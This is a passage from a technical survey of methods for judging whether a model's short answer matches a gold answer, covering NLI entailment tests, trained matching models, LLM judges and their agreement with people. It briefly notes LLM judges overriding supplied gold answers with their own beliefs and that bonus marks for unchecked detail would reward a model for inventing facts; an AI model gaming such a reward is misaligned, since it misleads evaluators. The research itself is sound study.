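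The entailment method itself also seems to have helped. GPT-3.5 agreed with people more often when it tested entailment than when it judged answers directly, for every system except DPR+FiD. But Yao and Barbosa took the direct-judging figures from the EVOUNA paper, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of GPT-3.5.

Randomness in GPT-3.5's output had little effect. Yao and Barbosa repeated the process with four random seeds on 2,000 answers from each benchmark. The rewritten statements were identical about 85% of the time, and overall accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point.

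### How much the choice of rule matters

On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 classified 10,061 answers as equivalent to the gold answer, 514 as superior, 1,000 as inferior and 3,470 as incorrect. The choice among the four decision rules can affect only the superior and inferior answers, which made up about 10% of the total on Natural Questions and 6.5% on TriviaQA.

Yao and Barbosa also tried accepting a candidate only if it entails the gold answer, which excludes the inferior group. Averaged over the five systems, accuracy on Natural Questions was 89.9%, compared with 90.0% for the "either" rule. On TriviaQA it was 93.1%, compared with 94.3%.

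These figures imply that annotators accepted about half of the inferior answers on Natural Questions and about six in ten on TriviaQA. Yao and Barbosa justify the "either" rule by pointing out that EVOUNA's guidelines accept answers at any level of detail. Annotators would have accepted nearly all the inferior answers if they had followed those guidelines consistently and GPT-3.5 had labelled every pair correctly. Either they found many of the answers too vague, or GPT-3.5 labelled pairs as entailment when they were not.

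### Partial marks for inferior answers

Because inferior answers vary so much in quality, Yao and Barbosa propose giving them partial marks. The idea is that a candidate deserves more credit if it takes less reasoning to get there from the gold answer. GPT-3.5 lists the steps that lead from the gold statement to the candidate's, and marks any step that requires outside information or an assumption. For "Nova Scotia", it lists three:

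1. The show is filmed on Oak Island.
2. Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, Canada (outside information).
3. Therefore, the show is filmed in Nova Scotia, Canada.

One of their formulas converts the list into a score:

score = −10 × steps − 3 × pieces of outside information − 5 × assumptions

"Nova Scotia" gets −10 × 3 − 3 × 1, or −33. This number is useful only for ranking answers, so a developer would have to convert it to a fraction of a mark before averaging it with other scores. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 can read the steps and rate the difficulty of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

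Yao and Barbosa used ROC AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how well each score separated answers that people accepted from those they rejected. Scores based on the reasoning steps reached 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1. GPT-3.5's ratings of answers from 1 to 5, made without listing any steps, reached 0.88, so most of the advantage over token F1 did not require the steps.

It is also unclear how much the details of the formula matter. One version counts only steps and another counts only outside information and assumptions, yet all versions scored between 0.9118 and 0.9120. The paper does not specify whether these figures cover all answers or only the inferior ones. If they cover all answers, the sorting into four groups may account for most of the result. In a separate test on the inferior answers alone, the scores were significantly higher for answers that people had accepted,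 but so were token F1 and the direct ratings.

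## Trained matching models and prompted language models

Bulian and colleagues' definition allows an answer to add relevant detail, but not misleading or excessive detail. Entailment labels cannot distinguish between these, because a helpful answer and a padded one can both entail the gold answer. Two alternatives are to train a model directly on human verdicts and to use an LLM judge.

### BEM

Bulian and colleagues trained BEM, short for BERT matching, on 9,090 of the rated answer pairs they had collected from SQuAD. BERT takes the candidate, the gold answer and the question as a single text, separated by markers, and outputs the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the gold answer. They expected judging equivalence to be easier than answering questions, because the model already has a correct answer to check against.

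On the test ratings, BEM matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 82.9% with a tuned cut-off. BEM made about 40% fewer errors than token F1 with the tuned cut-off. Tuning BEM's own cut-off barely changed its accuracy. A symmetric version of BEM reached only 84.6%, which suggests that much of BEM's advantage depends on distinguishing the gold answer from the candidate.

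BEM was about equally accurate on answers from BiDAF, XLNet and Luke, although it was trained on answers from a different system. Token F1 was less accurate on the stronger systems' answers.

Bulian and colleagues also varied the input, and measured accuracy on XLNet's answers to SQuAD's development questions.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two answers | 89.3% |
| The two answers and the question | 90.7% |
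| The two answers, the question and the passage | 89.5% |

Adding the question removed about one error in eight, but also adding the passage cancelled most of that gain. Bulian and colleagues suggest that too few training examples depend on the passage for the model to learn from it. Examples that do depend on it are also harder for people to rate consistently, and most of a passage is irrelevant to the comparison. The final version of BEM therefore uses the question but not the passage. Each figure comes from the best model of its kind, so differences of about one point may be partly due to chance.

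Two earlier models take different inputs. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *MOCHA*, collected human scores for 40,000 answers and used them to train LERC, which takes the passage, the question and both answers. LERC matched 80.7% of the verdicts in BEM's test data, slightly fewer than tuned token F1 did. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, used a model trained on general sentence similarity, which takes only the two answers. For SQuAD answers with no words in common, where token F1 is always 0, its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.56. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) found that such models do poorly on names.

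### Matching models outside their training data

A model trained on judgments of SQuAD answers may not work on other kinds of answers. In a first check, Bulian and colleagues judged 300 non-matching answers to NQ-Open questions and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. But the system that produced those answers copied them from passages, as SQuAD systems do.

BEM did poorly on ROPES, the dataset whose questions usually offer two options. *CFMatch* compared several evaluators with human verdicts on 1,688 ROPES answers from Flan-T5 XL, a generative language model. BEM misjudged 702 of the answers (42%), while exact match wrongly rejected 102. Token F1 made 51 errors with a cut-off of 0.5 and 303 with a cut-off of 0.3.

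BEM often accepted the wrong option, such as "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" or "planet B" for "planet A". Neural models tend to represent such words similarly because they occur in similar contexts. Training on SQuAD probably did little to help BEM distinguish them, since few SQuAD questions require choosing between opposites. About 70% of the training pairs were equivalent, which may also have led BEM to accept too many answers here, as it did on DIVER-QA.

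*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a later version of *CFMatch*, reported a broader test on eight datasets, including NQ-Open, HotpotQA and contestants' responses from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but not ROPES. A matching model similar to BEM but built on RoBERTa, a newer variant of BERT, agreed with people about as consistently across the datasets as GPT-4 did. It still made errors on pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". Trained matching models can therefore transfer to many datasets, but they are risky where a wrong answer is likely to be the opposite of the right one or closely related to it.

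PEDANTS is also the name of Li and colleagues' own evaluator, which relies on rules from trivia contests. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when".
2. Another classifier predicts which of seven rules applies. One rule accepts well-known alternative names, for example, and another requires exact dates.
3. A final classifier combines these predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words in the question and answers.

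"Joseph Biden" scored against "Joe Biden" and "2021" scored against "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but PEDANTS is designed to accept the name and reject the date. Li and colleagues trained it on Bulian and colleagues' examples and others generated by GPT-4. It takes up only 5 MB.

PEDANTS did better than the RoBERTa model on short answers and worse on long ones. PEDANTS has a limited vocabulary, so when an answer uses a word missing from its training data, such as "chilly" for "cold", it does little more than count overlapping words. The comparison favours PEDANTS somewhat, because the annotators who judged most of the test answers followed the same rules that PEDANTS had learned.

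### BERT-as-a-Judge

Human judgments are expensive, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Nemotron-Super-v1.5, the large language model that judged answers in their study, to label about a million training examples. They then trained a BERT-style model with 210 million parameters to predict these labels from the question, candidate answer and gold answer. Training took about 20 GPU-hours.

The table compares this model, BERT-as-a-Judge, with ROUGE-L and two much larger LLMs used as judges. It gives the percentage of verdicts that matched Nemotron's on the four passage-based tasks. The training data included SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, but not CoQA or DROP. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic.

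| Task | ROUGE-L | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| HotpotQA | 75.6 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| CoQA | 67.0 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| DROP | 77.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |

BERT-as-a-Judge beat ROUGE-L by at least 11 points on every task, including those outside its training data. It also beat both LLM judges on the two tasks it was trained on, but Gemma-3 did better on the other two. A small trained model can therefore compete with a judge nearly 60 times its size, especially on the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

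Because Nemotron labelled both the training and the test data, BERT-as-a-Judge could gain points by copying Nemotron's mistakes. People disagreed with about 3% of Nemotron's labels on SQuAD 2.0. BERT-as-a-Judge would still lead Gemma-3 by about 2 points on SQuAD 2.0 even if it had copied all of those mistakes and Gemma-3 had copied none, but its lead of roughly one point on HotpotQA could disappear.

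BERT-as-a-Judge's accuracy also depends on the format of the answers. The main tests used answers in the "Final answer:" format. When the language models could answer freely, BERT-as-a-Judge was 84.3% accurate on the passage-based tasks. A version trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a version without the question. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on the passage-based tasks, a larger effect than Bulian and colleagues found, but did not change on mathematics problems. The question is often needed to compare phrases from a passage, but usually not to compare numbers. Neither experiment used an ordinary NLI model, but both support attaching the question when the answers are short phrases.

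### What an LLM judge is asked to do

An LLM judge needs instructions instead of training examples. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, describe one prompt as the de facto standard for question answering. It comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same grading instructions. The prompt gives the judge some worked examples, then the question, the gold answer and the candidate, and asks for one of three grades:

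- **Correct:** the candidate contains all the important information in the gold answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** a statement in the candidate contradicts the gold answer.
- **Not attempted:** the candidate lacks important information from the gold answer but does not contradict it.

Further instructions cover common difficulties. If the gold answer is "120k", the judge should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. If the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" is enough to match "San Francisco, California". The judge should accept a misspelled name if it clearly refers to the same person.

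The three grades closely resemble entailment, contradiction and neutral, with the candidate answer as the premise and the gold answer as the hypothesis, but they are not identical. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" counts as incorrect under the prompt because it is treated as a complete list, although naming one daughter does not strictly contradict "Malia and Sasha". If the candidate answer also expresses uncertainty about the other name, the grade becomes "not attempted".

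Other prompts are less specific. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ask the judge model whether the candidate's final answer is "semantically equivalent to the REFERENCE with respect to the QUESTION". Like Q-squared and Balamurali and Cheng's method, this compares the meaning of two answers given their question. But the prompt does not name a relation or a direction, so the judge model must decide how much extra or missing detail is acceptable. An entailment rule fixes this in advance, and a longer prompt such as SimpleQA's does so partly through examples.

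The two approaches can use the same model. Yao and Barbosa's entailment evaluator is a prompted language model that differs from an ordinary LLM judge mainly in its instructions.

### Agreement between LLM judges and people

LLM judges are now commonly used to score open-ended answers, and they agree with people much more often than GPT-3.5 did in 2023. Having the gold answer is important to this agreement. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) judge answers to mathematics problems with and without the gold answer. They used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, to measure the model's agreement with a rule-based checker. Agreement was 0.98 with the gold answer and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with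 the gold answer.

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, but Chandak and colleagues also graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two benchmarks of difficult academic questions. When recent language models were given the gold answer, they agreed with the human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues say that the results would have been much less convincing two years earlier.

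A larger comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three people had each scored as wrong, partly right or right. Kappa between two people averaged 0.801. The best models matched or slightly exceeded this, including Mixtral-8x22B at 0.813 and GPT-4.5 at 0.806. Larger models did not always do better; Gemma-3 27B reached 0.812, while Llama-3.1 405B reached 0.790.

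Two benchmarks from 2026 report that newer language-model judges agree closely with humans. In *DocScope*, which tests long-document understanding, Qwen3.6-Plus matched human verdicts on 97.3% of 150 answers, with a kappa of 0.946. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, a smaller Qwen3.6 model matched 95.8% of individual human judgments, while two annotators agreed with each other 93.7% of the time. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement with it.

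Agreement was lower, at 88.3%, in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation. Nearly all the errors were false rejections. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters had accepted, but accepted only 3% of those they had rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the gold answer but less specific, and the raters had been more lenient.

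### When the gold answer conflicts with the judge's knowledge

A judge should compare the candidate with the gold answer it receives, but a language model also has knowledge from training. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the gold answer by replacing the gold answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones. Random replacements were answers of the same type from other questions, and plausible replacements were believable mistakes written by GPT-5.

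Each question had two generated candidates, one that agreed with the original gold answer and one that agreed with the replacement. Each candidate was paired with both gold answers, giving four pairs per question. A judge that follows the gold answer should accept the two matching pairs and reject the other two.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. The figures for the original gold answers come from the test with random replacements.

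| Judge | Original gold answer | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

Most of GPT-4o's errors were false rejections. When the candidate matched a randomly substituted gold answer, GPT-4o accepted the candidate only 14% of the time. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the gold answer and the candidate are "Bing Russell". GPT-4o rejected the candidate, writing that the gold answer was incorrect and that the enemy is Shere Khan.

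The drop was smaller on questions about facts that change quickly and larger when the replacement was a famous person, which suggests that the judges relied on strong associations from training. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to use only the gold answer reduced its drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it helped with plausible replacements.

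Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but in their own results it affected GPT-5 much less, and that model's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The problem matters more for older or cheaper judges, which researchers still use. *Over-Searching*, for instance, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default judge.

Randomly chosen gold answers are also much stranger than the errors in real benchmarks. In another test, Lee and colleagues selected questions that a judge had answered differently from the original gold answer, and replaced the gold answer with the judge's own. Accuracy was nearly the same with either gold answer. This suggests that a judge can usually follow a real gold answer even when it would have answered differently.

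Whether a judge errs by overruling a wrong gold answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. This would be an error under Wang and colleagues' guidelines for annotators, but not under Kamalloo and colleagues'. A judge that sometimes follows the gold answer and sometimes overrules it is unreliable for either purpose.

### Cost, repeatability, transparency and labels

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the cost of judging 10,000 answers. They ran the RoBERTa model and Prometheus 2, an open language model trained for evaluation, on one GPU. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's servers.

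| Evaluator | Time | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
| RoBERTa matching model | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| Prometheus 2 | 19 hours | 12 GB | none |
| GPT-4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | unknown | $120 |

Methods that required more computation were not always more accurate. Prometheus 2, which was trained to grade long responses, often misjudged short ones. For example, it gave "four" a low rating when the gold answer was "four albums".

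The GPT-4 price is out of date, and small recent models can do the same work. Chandak and colleagues found that scoring a benchmark with an LLM judge cost no more than running it as a multiple-choice test. Cost still matters when a program must judge answers repeatedly during training. Without a GPU, BERT-as-a-Judge takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop, or roughly half an hour for 10,000 answers.

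Repeatability depends mostly on who controls the model. A matching model or NLI model with fixed weights gives the same verdicts years later, and an open-weight LLM judge can come close if the prompt and settings stay the same. But a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Results also depend on the choice of judge and the prompt. In *AMA-Bench*, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of 300 answers and with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%, so changing the judge would have changed about one verdict in 13. With the prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with random replacements was 74.3 points instead of 48.7.

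BEM is the least transparent of these evaluators because it outputs only a probability. PEDANTS also identifies the rule it applied, and an entailment evaluator shows which answer entails the other. An LLM judge can explain its verdict. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached the verdict, but it can reveal a mistake. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overruled the gold answer.

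Trained matching models need the most labels. Bulian and colleagues paid for human ratings, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues obtained labels from a language model and used people only to check a sample. An off-the-shelf NLI model or an LLM judge can be used without labels from the benchmark. Developers still need some human verdicts to measure how well it performs there, since agreement in the 2026 benchmarks ranged from 88% to 97%.

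## Whether a correct answer may say more or less than the gold answer

A candidate answer often contains the gold answer plus extra information, such as a date, a location or an explanation. Most people would still accept it if the addition is true, but some would reject it if the addition is false. Checking entailment between the candidate and the gold answer cannot distinguish true additions from false ones, however good the NLI model is.

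### Why the two tests treat true and false additions alike

The table again uses the question of where *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, with "Oak Island" as the gold answer. It assumes that the evaluator has no information about the place beyond the two answers.

| Candidate | Candidate entails gold | Gold entails candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Island, in Nova Scotia (true addition) | yes | no |
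| Oak Island, in Newfoundland (false addition) | yes | no |
| Oak Island and Prince Edward Island | yes | no |
| Oak Island or Prince Edward Island | no | yes |
| possibly Oak Island | no | yes |
| on an island | no | yes |

Adding a claim to a statement does not remove anything the statement already entails. If a show was filmed on "Oak Island, in Newfoundland", it was filmed on Oak Island, so the candidate-to-gold test accepts this answer despite the wrong province. For the same reason, it would accept an answer with any number of further false claims.

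The gold answer names no province, so it entails neither "in Nova Scotia" nor "in Newfoundland", and both the two-way test and the gold-to-candidate test reject these answers. But the gold-to-candidate test accepts answers with very little information, such as "on an island". It would also accept "somewhere in Canada" if it used some basic geography.

The true addition and the false one have the same pair of labels, so any rule based only on those labels must give both the same verdict. Telling them apart requires another source of facts, such as a passage, an encyclopedia or what a language model has retained from training.

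This argument has two limits. In strict logic, adding text to an answer never cancels an entailment, but in ordinary reading it can. If the gold answer is "Oak Island", nobody would infer it from "Oak Island. No, sorry, Prince Edward Island." A good NLI model can therefore reject an answer that states the gold answer and then withdraws it, but not one that adds a false claim about something else.

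The two-way test is also limited by what the reader already knows. For a reader who knows where the island is, the gold answer entails the true addition and contradicts the false one, so the test judges both correctly. But a reader who also knew where the show is filmed could infer the gold answer from any candidate, even "somewhere in Canada". The reader would need to know enough to check the addition without already knowing the answer.

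### Hedges and lists of options

Joining other answers to the gold answer with "and" adds information, so the resulting list, such as "Oak Island and Prince Edward Island", still entails the gold answer. A system could therefore pass the candidate-to-gold test by naming every plausible place. A list joined by "or" is weaker than the gold answer, so it fails that test. It still passes the gold-to-candidate test, and therefore also the rule that accepts entailment in either direction.

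Hedged answers get the same labels as "or" lists, although graders may want to treat them differently. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, permits hedging if the candidate includes the full gold answer and nothing incorrect or contradictory, so "Possibly Oak Island" could pass. Under the grading prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents during a conversation, the judge must reject a reply that offers several possible answers without choosing one, such as "Oak Island or Prince Edward Island".

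More facts would not help here, because the difference is whether the system committed to one answer. The grammar of an answer doesn't always show this. For a SQuAD question about what acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the gold answer was "HIV/AIDS" and one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If "or" marks a choice between two possibilities, this is weaker than the gold answer. But Bulian and colleagues' annotators accepted it, presumably because they read it as naming two real causes.

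Grading prompts also differ in whether they allow false details. SimpleQA's prompt does not allow any incorrect information in a hedged answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* allows extra details that do not change or contradict the answer, so a wrong publication date would pass if the question asked only for the author.

The most lenient prompt, from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tells the judge to accept a reply if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, but to reject a reply that agrees with a stored wrong answer. A reply that gives both answers meets both conditions, so the judge has to choose between them. The judge agreed with one human rater on 90% of 235 responses and with another on 86%. Because the raters used the same criteria, these figures show that the judge followed the criteria but don't show whether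 the criteria are good.

### False claims in long answers

Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 86 answers from zero-shot InstructGPT that people had marked wrong. They classed 47 as unattributable, meaning they contained claims that no source supported. Used as judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. These errors affected about 10%, 6% and 3% of all 301 questions.

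Errors like these can affect rankings. BEM scored zero-shot InstructGPT 4 points above the few-shot version, and the InstructGPT judge scored it 9 points above, but people scored it 4 points below. The zero-shot version wrote longer answers, which left more room for false claims.

These counts often concern wrong answers rather than correct answers with a false addition. In one example, InstructGPT described in convincing detail how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, although he won it in 1976. The error is in the answer itself, so a sound candidate-to-gold test could catch it. When Kamalloo and colleagues classified correct long answers, they also considered only the part that answered the question. Their counts are good evidence that evaluators from 2022 and 2023 accepted fluent wrong answers, but weaker evidence about false side details.

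Bulian and colleagues report that a generative system may add a middle name or a more exact date that the source does not support. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted such answers. It had been trained only on answers copied from Wikipedia passages, where additions would usually have been true, so it had little opportunity to learn that a plausible addition can be false.

### Short and long versions of the same answer

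The two-way test has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a correct answer for being longer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured this in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. For each NQ-Open question, they sampled 20 answers from a language model, kept those that an LLM judge marked correct, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair might contain "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that names Darwin and adds the year of publication.

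The researchers used an NLI model to estimate the probability of entailment in each direction, then averaged the two. The mean over 1,000 pairs was 0.291. They attribute the low score to extra detail in the longer answer that the shorter one does not entail.

That can explain only part of the result. If the longer answer had nearly always entailed the shorter one, the average could not have fallen much below 0.5, even with no entailment in the other direction. The NLI model must often have missed entailment in the direction where it should hold. Another of their tests suggests that the model handled sentence fragments poorly. When they compared complete sentences with bare gold answers, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris", the mean was even lower, at 0.265, although such pairs need not differ in detail. Rewriting the answers as statements might therefore have raised both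 figures.

Hoche and colleagues propose replacing the NLI model with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Their encoder reads the question with one answer at a time, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Training worked as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times.
2. A larger language model compared every answer with the gold answer and marked it correct or incorrect.
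3. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.
4. For each question, they repeatedly drew two correct answers and one incorrect one, and trained the encoder to place the correct pair closer together.

For each set of three answers, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, similarity of correct and incorrect − similarity of the two correct + 0.2)

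If the first correct answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the second and 0.6 to the incorrect answer, the penalty is 0.1. The penalty is 0 once the first similarity exceeds the other by at least 0.2. The incorrect answer addresses the same question and often has similar wording, so the encoder has to use the fact that differs to tell the answers apart.

On the 1,000 short and long pairs, the trained encoder gave a mean similarity of 0.801. The gap between this and the NLI model's 0.291 means little by itself, because one is a cosine and the other an entailment probability. The encoder's scores for answers with the key fact changed, such as "Alfred Wallace" for "Charles Darwin", are more informative. Their mean similarity was 0.91 before training and 0.45 afterwards. The encoder had learned to give little weight to length and much more to a changed key fact. The paper gives no NLI score for the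 changed pairs, so it doesn't show how well the NLI model would have separated them from the short and long pairs.

The encoder also improved uncertainty estimates, the task it was built for. Replacing the two-way test with the encoder raised the ROC AUC of semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers from 0.610 to 0.726, averaged over 18 combinations of models and datasets. With another uncertainty method, removing the question from both training and testing lowered the average slightly, from 0.759 to 0.742.

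None of this solves the problem of false additions, because the training method assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. An answer with the right author and the wrong year may well count as correct when the judge compares it with a gold answer that contains only the author, and the encoder would then learn to ignore the year. In 232 correct TriviaQA answers, the word piece with the most weight fell inside the gold answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. This focus keeps a true side detail from lowering the score, but it probably does the same for a false one. Hoche and colleagues do not report testing answers with a correct key fact and a false side detail.

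### CAP and its eight classes

Yotkova and colleagues replace the choice between correct and incorrect with eight classes, two of which are for answers that add something. Their metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP), applies an NLI model to the rewritten statements in both directions. In each direction, it calculates

one-way score = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

and then combines the two:

CAP = 0.85 × (gold-to-candidate score) + 0.15 × (candidate-to-gold score)

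The researchers chose the weights using 1,000 examples that they did not use for the main results. The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied. The mean scores come from examples that human annotators labelled.

| Class | Candidate | Mean CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | repeats the gold answer | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | has the same meaning in other words | 0.87 |
| Alternative-correct | gives a different correct answer | 0.32 |
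| Overinclusive-valid | adds true information | 0.50 |
| Partial | gives only part of the gold answer | 0.78 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | adds false information | 0.38 |
| Invalid | is wrong | 0.15 |
| Contradictory | contradicts the gold answer or the question's premise | 0.04 |

CAP scores partial answers far higher than complete answers with true additions, the reverse of the intended order, because it weights the two directions of entailment unequally. Suppose the NLI model assigns each correct label a probability of 1. The gold answer entails a partial answer, but the label from the partial answer to the gold answer is neutral, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 0.895. For a complete answer with an addition, the two labels are swapped, and CAP is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1, or 0.405. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge this confusion and give the same explanation.

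Changing the weights would not fix this, because with these idealised labels true and false additions get the same score under any weights. The intended order puts partial answers below true additions and above false ones, which is impossible when the two kinds of addition score the same. Giving more weight to the candidate-to-gold direction would raise true additions above partial answers, but it would raise false additions above them too. In each of the five weight settings that the paper reports, 4 out of 25 class pairs were in the wrong order.

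In practice, CAP partly separated true additions from false ones, scoring the true addition higher in 69% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Yotkova and colleagues suggest that the NLI model recognised some false additions as contradictions, which would mean it used facts from its training. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the true and false additions under different instructions, so differences in style may also have contributed.

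CAP did much better than the metrics it was compared with. On 7,827 test examples, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the intended order. COMET, a trained metric from machine translation, scored 0.27, and BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore scored between 0.11 and 0.17. But the comparison did not include the stronger alternatives, which are BEM, Yao and Barbosa's evaluator, and an LLM judge. CAP was also the worst of the six metrics at ranking answers with true additions above partial answers. It got 16% of those comparisons right, while METEOR got 71%.

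The researchers also measured how often these classes occur in real answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions, and people assigned 2,997 of the answers to classes. True additions made up 18% of them (552 answers), partial answers 12% (361) and false additions 1% (29). On these answers, rejecting every addition would cause far more errors than accepting every addition.

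The proportions depend on the setting, however. The prompt asked for concise answers without elaboration, and longer replies would contain more claims that could be false. Only one annotator labelled each answer, so some false details may have gone unnoticed.

### Barring, rewarding or checking extra detail

Bulian and colleagues' definition of answer equivalence excludes answers that add false information. Their annotators could apply this definition because they had the Wikipedia passage, which supplied the facts needed to check the additions. BEM has to approximate the annotators' judgments without the passage.

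Yao and Barbosa instead rank "superior" answers, which add information, above equivalent ones, and suggest giving them bonus marks. Their data support this on Natural Questions but not on TriviaQA. The odds that people had accepted a superior answer were 1.35 times the odds for an equivalent one on Natural Questions, but only 0.17 times on TriviaQA. If people had accepted 95% of the equivalent answers on TriviaQA, for example, they would have accepted about 76% of the superior ones.

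The TriviaQA result is based on fewer than 170 superior answers and may be partly due to mistakes in GPT-3.5's entailment labels. False side details are a less likely cause, because EVOUNA's annotators judged only the direct answer, not the explanation after it. For the same reason, high agreement with EVOUNA's verdicts does not show that accepting every added detail is safe. The risk would grow if developers used such scores to train models, a possibility Yao and Barbosa mention, because a bonus for unchecked detail would reward a model for inventing it.

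A third approach divides answers into separate claims. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the gold answer. For factual questions, a language model extracts the gold answer's key points, and an NLI model checks whether the response entails each one. One question asks for the five tallest mountains and the average height of their peaks. A response that leaves out one mountain misses a key point, so the method identifies what is missing. But a response that covers every point and adds a false claim about who first climbed Everest still passes every check.

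Measured by Kendall's tau, *MinosEval*'s rankings of responses agreed with human rankings better than the other methods' rankings did on three of four datasets. The margins were small, for example 0.45 against 0.41 for a language model that ranked all the responses at once. The results do not isolate the effect of the key points, because they also include questions without a factual answer, which Fan and colleagues handle differently.

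Catching false additions requires splitting the candidate as well. FActScore, a method by Min and colleagues (2023), divides a long text into single facts and verifies each one. An evaluator for answers could combine the two ideas:

1. Split the candidate into claims.
2. Check whether the claims together entail the gold answer.
3. Look up each remaining claim in a passage or encyclopedia.
4. Apply a fixed policy to claims that are false or that the source doesn't mention.

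Splitting the answer into claims and looking each one up would distinguish "in Nova Scotia" from "in Newfoundland", but only because of the lookup, since splitting adds no facts. Errors also accumulate. If a reply contains five extra claims and each check is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five checks are right only 77% of the time. Yotkova and colleagues suggest splitting answers into parts to stop CAP from confusing true additions with partial answers.

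### Answers that say less

A true answer may also say less than the gold answer. Given some geography, the gold answer "Oak Island" entails both "Nova Scotia" and "somewhere in Canada", and both are true. Which of them is good enough depends on what the person asking needs, so more facts would not settle it.

Human judges differ on whether a correct answer may say more or less than the gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as answers to where the Citrus Bowl takes place. Bulian and colleagues' annotators did not treat "June" as equivalent to "every June".

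Under SimpleQA's grading prompt, "around 100k" and "more than 50k" both count as "not attempted" when the gold answer is "120k", so a vague answer earns no credit but does not count as an error. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark that uses a modified version of this scheme, adds the grade "unknown" for when the judge is unsure whether the two answers agree. Its developers found that this made the grading more accurate.

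Another solution is to store gold answers at several levels of detail. Yotkova and colleagues describe a method by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) that does this and scores each candidate for both accuracy and informativeness. Annotators could then accept "Nova Scotia" and leave out "Canada". This takes more annotation, but it addresses a weakness of graders that rely on gold answers alone. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* finds that such graders can miss correct answers that are less specific than the gold answer or that give only some of a question's many answers.

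## Whether matching needs knowledge that entailment models lack

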